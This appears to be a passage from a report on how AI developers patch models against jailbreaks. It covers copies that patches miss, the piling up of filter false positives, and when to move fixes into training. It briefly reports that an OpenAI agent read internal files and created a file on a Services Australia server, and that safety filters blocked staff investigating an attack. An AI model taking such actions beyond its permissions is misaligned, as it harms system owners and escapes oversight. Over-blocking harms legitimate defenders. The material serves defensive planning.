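Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of that second period. Researchers could get one by replaying disclosed jailbreaks, and simple rewordings of them, against live products every day and recording when each stopped working. In a July test, FAR.AI found that publicly documented techniques still worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but this is only a rough indication of how long the period lasts.

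### Copies that a patch does not reach

All these estimates assume that the company controls the model people use. It may not control every copy, and some customers use older versions even on its own servers.

| Copy of the model | Effect of a new filter | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Current version on the developer's servers | Protects it at once | Protects it from the next release |
| Older version that a customer has pinned | Protects it if the filter works with that version | None until the customer moves to the new version |
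| Copy on a customer's own servers | None until the customer installs the filter | None until the customer installs the new weights |
| Weights that anyone can download | None unless the person running them adds it | None on copies people already have |

Business customers pin a version, meaning they stay on a particular dated model, so that an update doesn't break their products. The developer can still put an ordinary text filter in front of that model. But a probe that reads the new model's activations may not work on the pinned one, and a fix in the new model's training won't affect it. The developer can set a date for retiring the old version, but then has to choose between leaving some customers exposed and disrupting their work.

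For copies on customers' servers, the vendor has to persuade each customer to install the patch. The small file that Arif and colleagues propose would make this easier, but the patch can still arrive late. Similarly, on Android phones, a fix to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, passes through several organisations before it reaches users. According to *Aftershock* (2026), fixes took a median of 21.5 days to reach the monthly Android kernel branches, and about 39% were still missing after 30 days. For releases on Google's Pixel phones, the median was 181 days, based on only eight cases.

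A public fix can also increase the danger to those who haven't installed it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites research showing that disclosing a software flaw and releasing its patch both lead to more attacks in the short run. Attackers can study a software patch to find out what it repairs. They might learn something similar by comparing a patched language model with an older copy, so vendors have good reason to tell customers with their own copies about a fix before announcing it publicly.

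Developers have the least control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can leave out the filter, ignore the update or retrain the model to stop refusing. The developer can publish a safer version but can't recall the old one. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes the problem as the loss of any "possibility of gatekeeping". It also gives the main argument for open weights, that only a downloaded model belongs to its user, free from restrictions that a company can change at any time.

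The hosting site Hugging Face had a practical reason to value that independence after OpenAI models broke into its systems. In a passage quoted by Willison, the company says its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran their own copy of the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which did help. Filters that block investigators as well as attackers can slow down the victim of an attack while the attacker uses a model without such filters.

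Patches also can't undo actions an agent has already taken. In its email to Services Australia, OpenAI wrote that its model had read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. Changing the model afterwards couldn't remove that file or make the information secret again. The agency's security staff had to investigate and secure the server.

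### When patches pile up

Each emergency patch solves an immediate problem and leaves behind something that staff have to maintain. One extra filter may have little effect on ordinary users, but the false positives of many filters add up. If a company runs 20 filters and each wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests, independently of the others, the share that at least one of them blocks is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0005)^{20} \approx 1\%$$

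On a service with 10 million requests a day, that is about 100,000 blocked requests, compared with 5,000 for one filter. Real filters often block the same requests by mistake, so the true total would probably be lower, but it would still grow with each added filter.

Testing also gets harder as patches accumulate. Twenty patches form 190 pairs, and any pair might interact badly, as the toxicity and bias prefixes did on Llama-2-7B. Staff may forget why an old patch exists, or not know what problem it hides, as happened with the workaround in Anthropic's decoding code.

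At some point the developer should move the fix into training. There are several good signs that it's time:

- attackers keep getting round the patch with small changes, so staff are repairing the same weakness again and again;
- the patch blocks a lot of legitimate work because the filter can't judge the context as well as the main model could;
- the fix has to work in copies that customers will run without the developer's filters;
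- the rule has stayed the same for long enough that the developer won't soon have to reverse it.

Rules that differ between countries or may change next month are better kept outside the weights, where staff can edit them, and so are temporary blocks that the company expects to narrow. A fix for the way a model talks about self-harm is a better candidate for training, because the model should behave well in every product that uses it. Anthropic chose training for Fable 5 after a quick edit to the model's system prompt.

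Waiting for the next scheduled training run usually makes sense, although Piet and colleagues write that safety training is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. The patch has to work until the new model is ready, so its owner needs to keep testing it against new jailbreak variations.

Retraining doesn't make a fix permanent, either. Three of the defences that Nasr and colleagues beat relied on training models to resist attacks, and the researchers conclude that training on a fixed set of known attacks doesn't generalise. In earlier work on image recognition, training gave meaningful protection only when the training process kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned. A developer should therefore train the model against the whole family of attacks that a jailbreak belongs to, then have people try to break the retrained model.

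The old patch should stay in place until tests show that the retrained model can resist the attack without it. Staff can switch the patch off in a test environment and run the original attack, its known variations and some new ones against the model. If the model resists them, the company can remove the patch and stop blocking the harmless requests that it caught by mistake.
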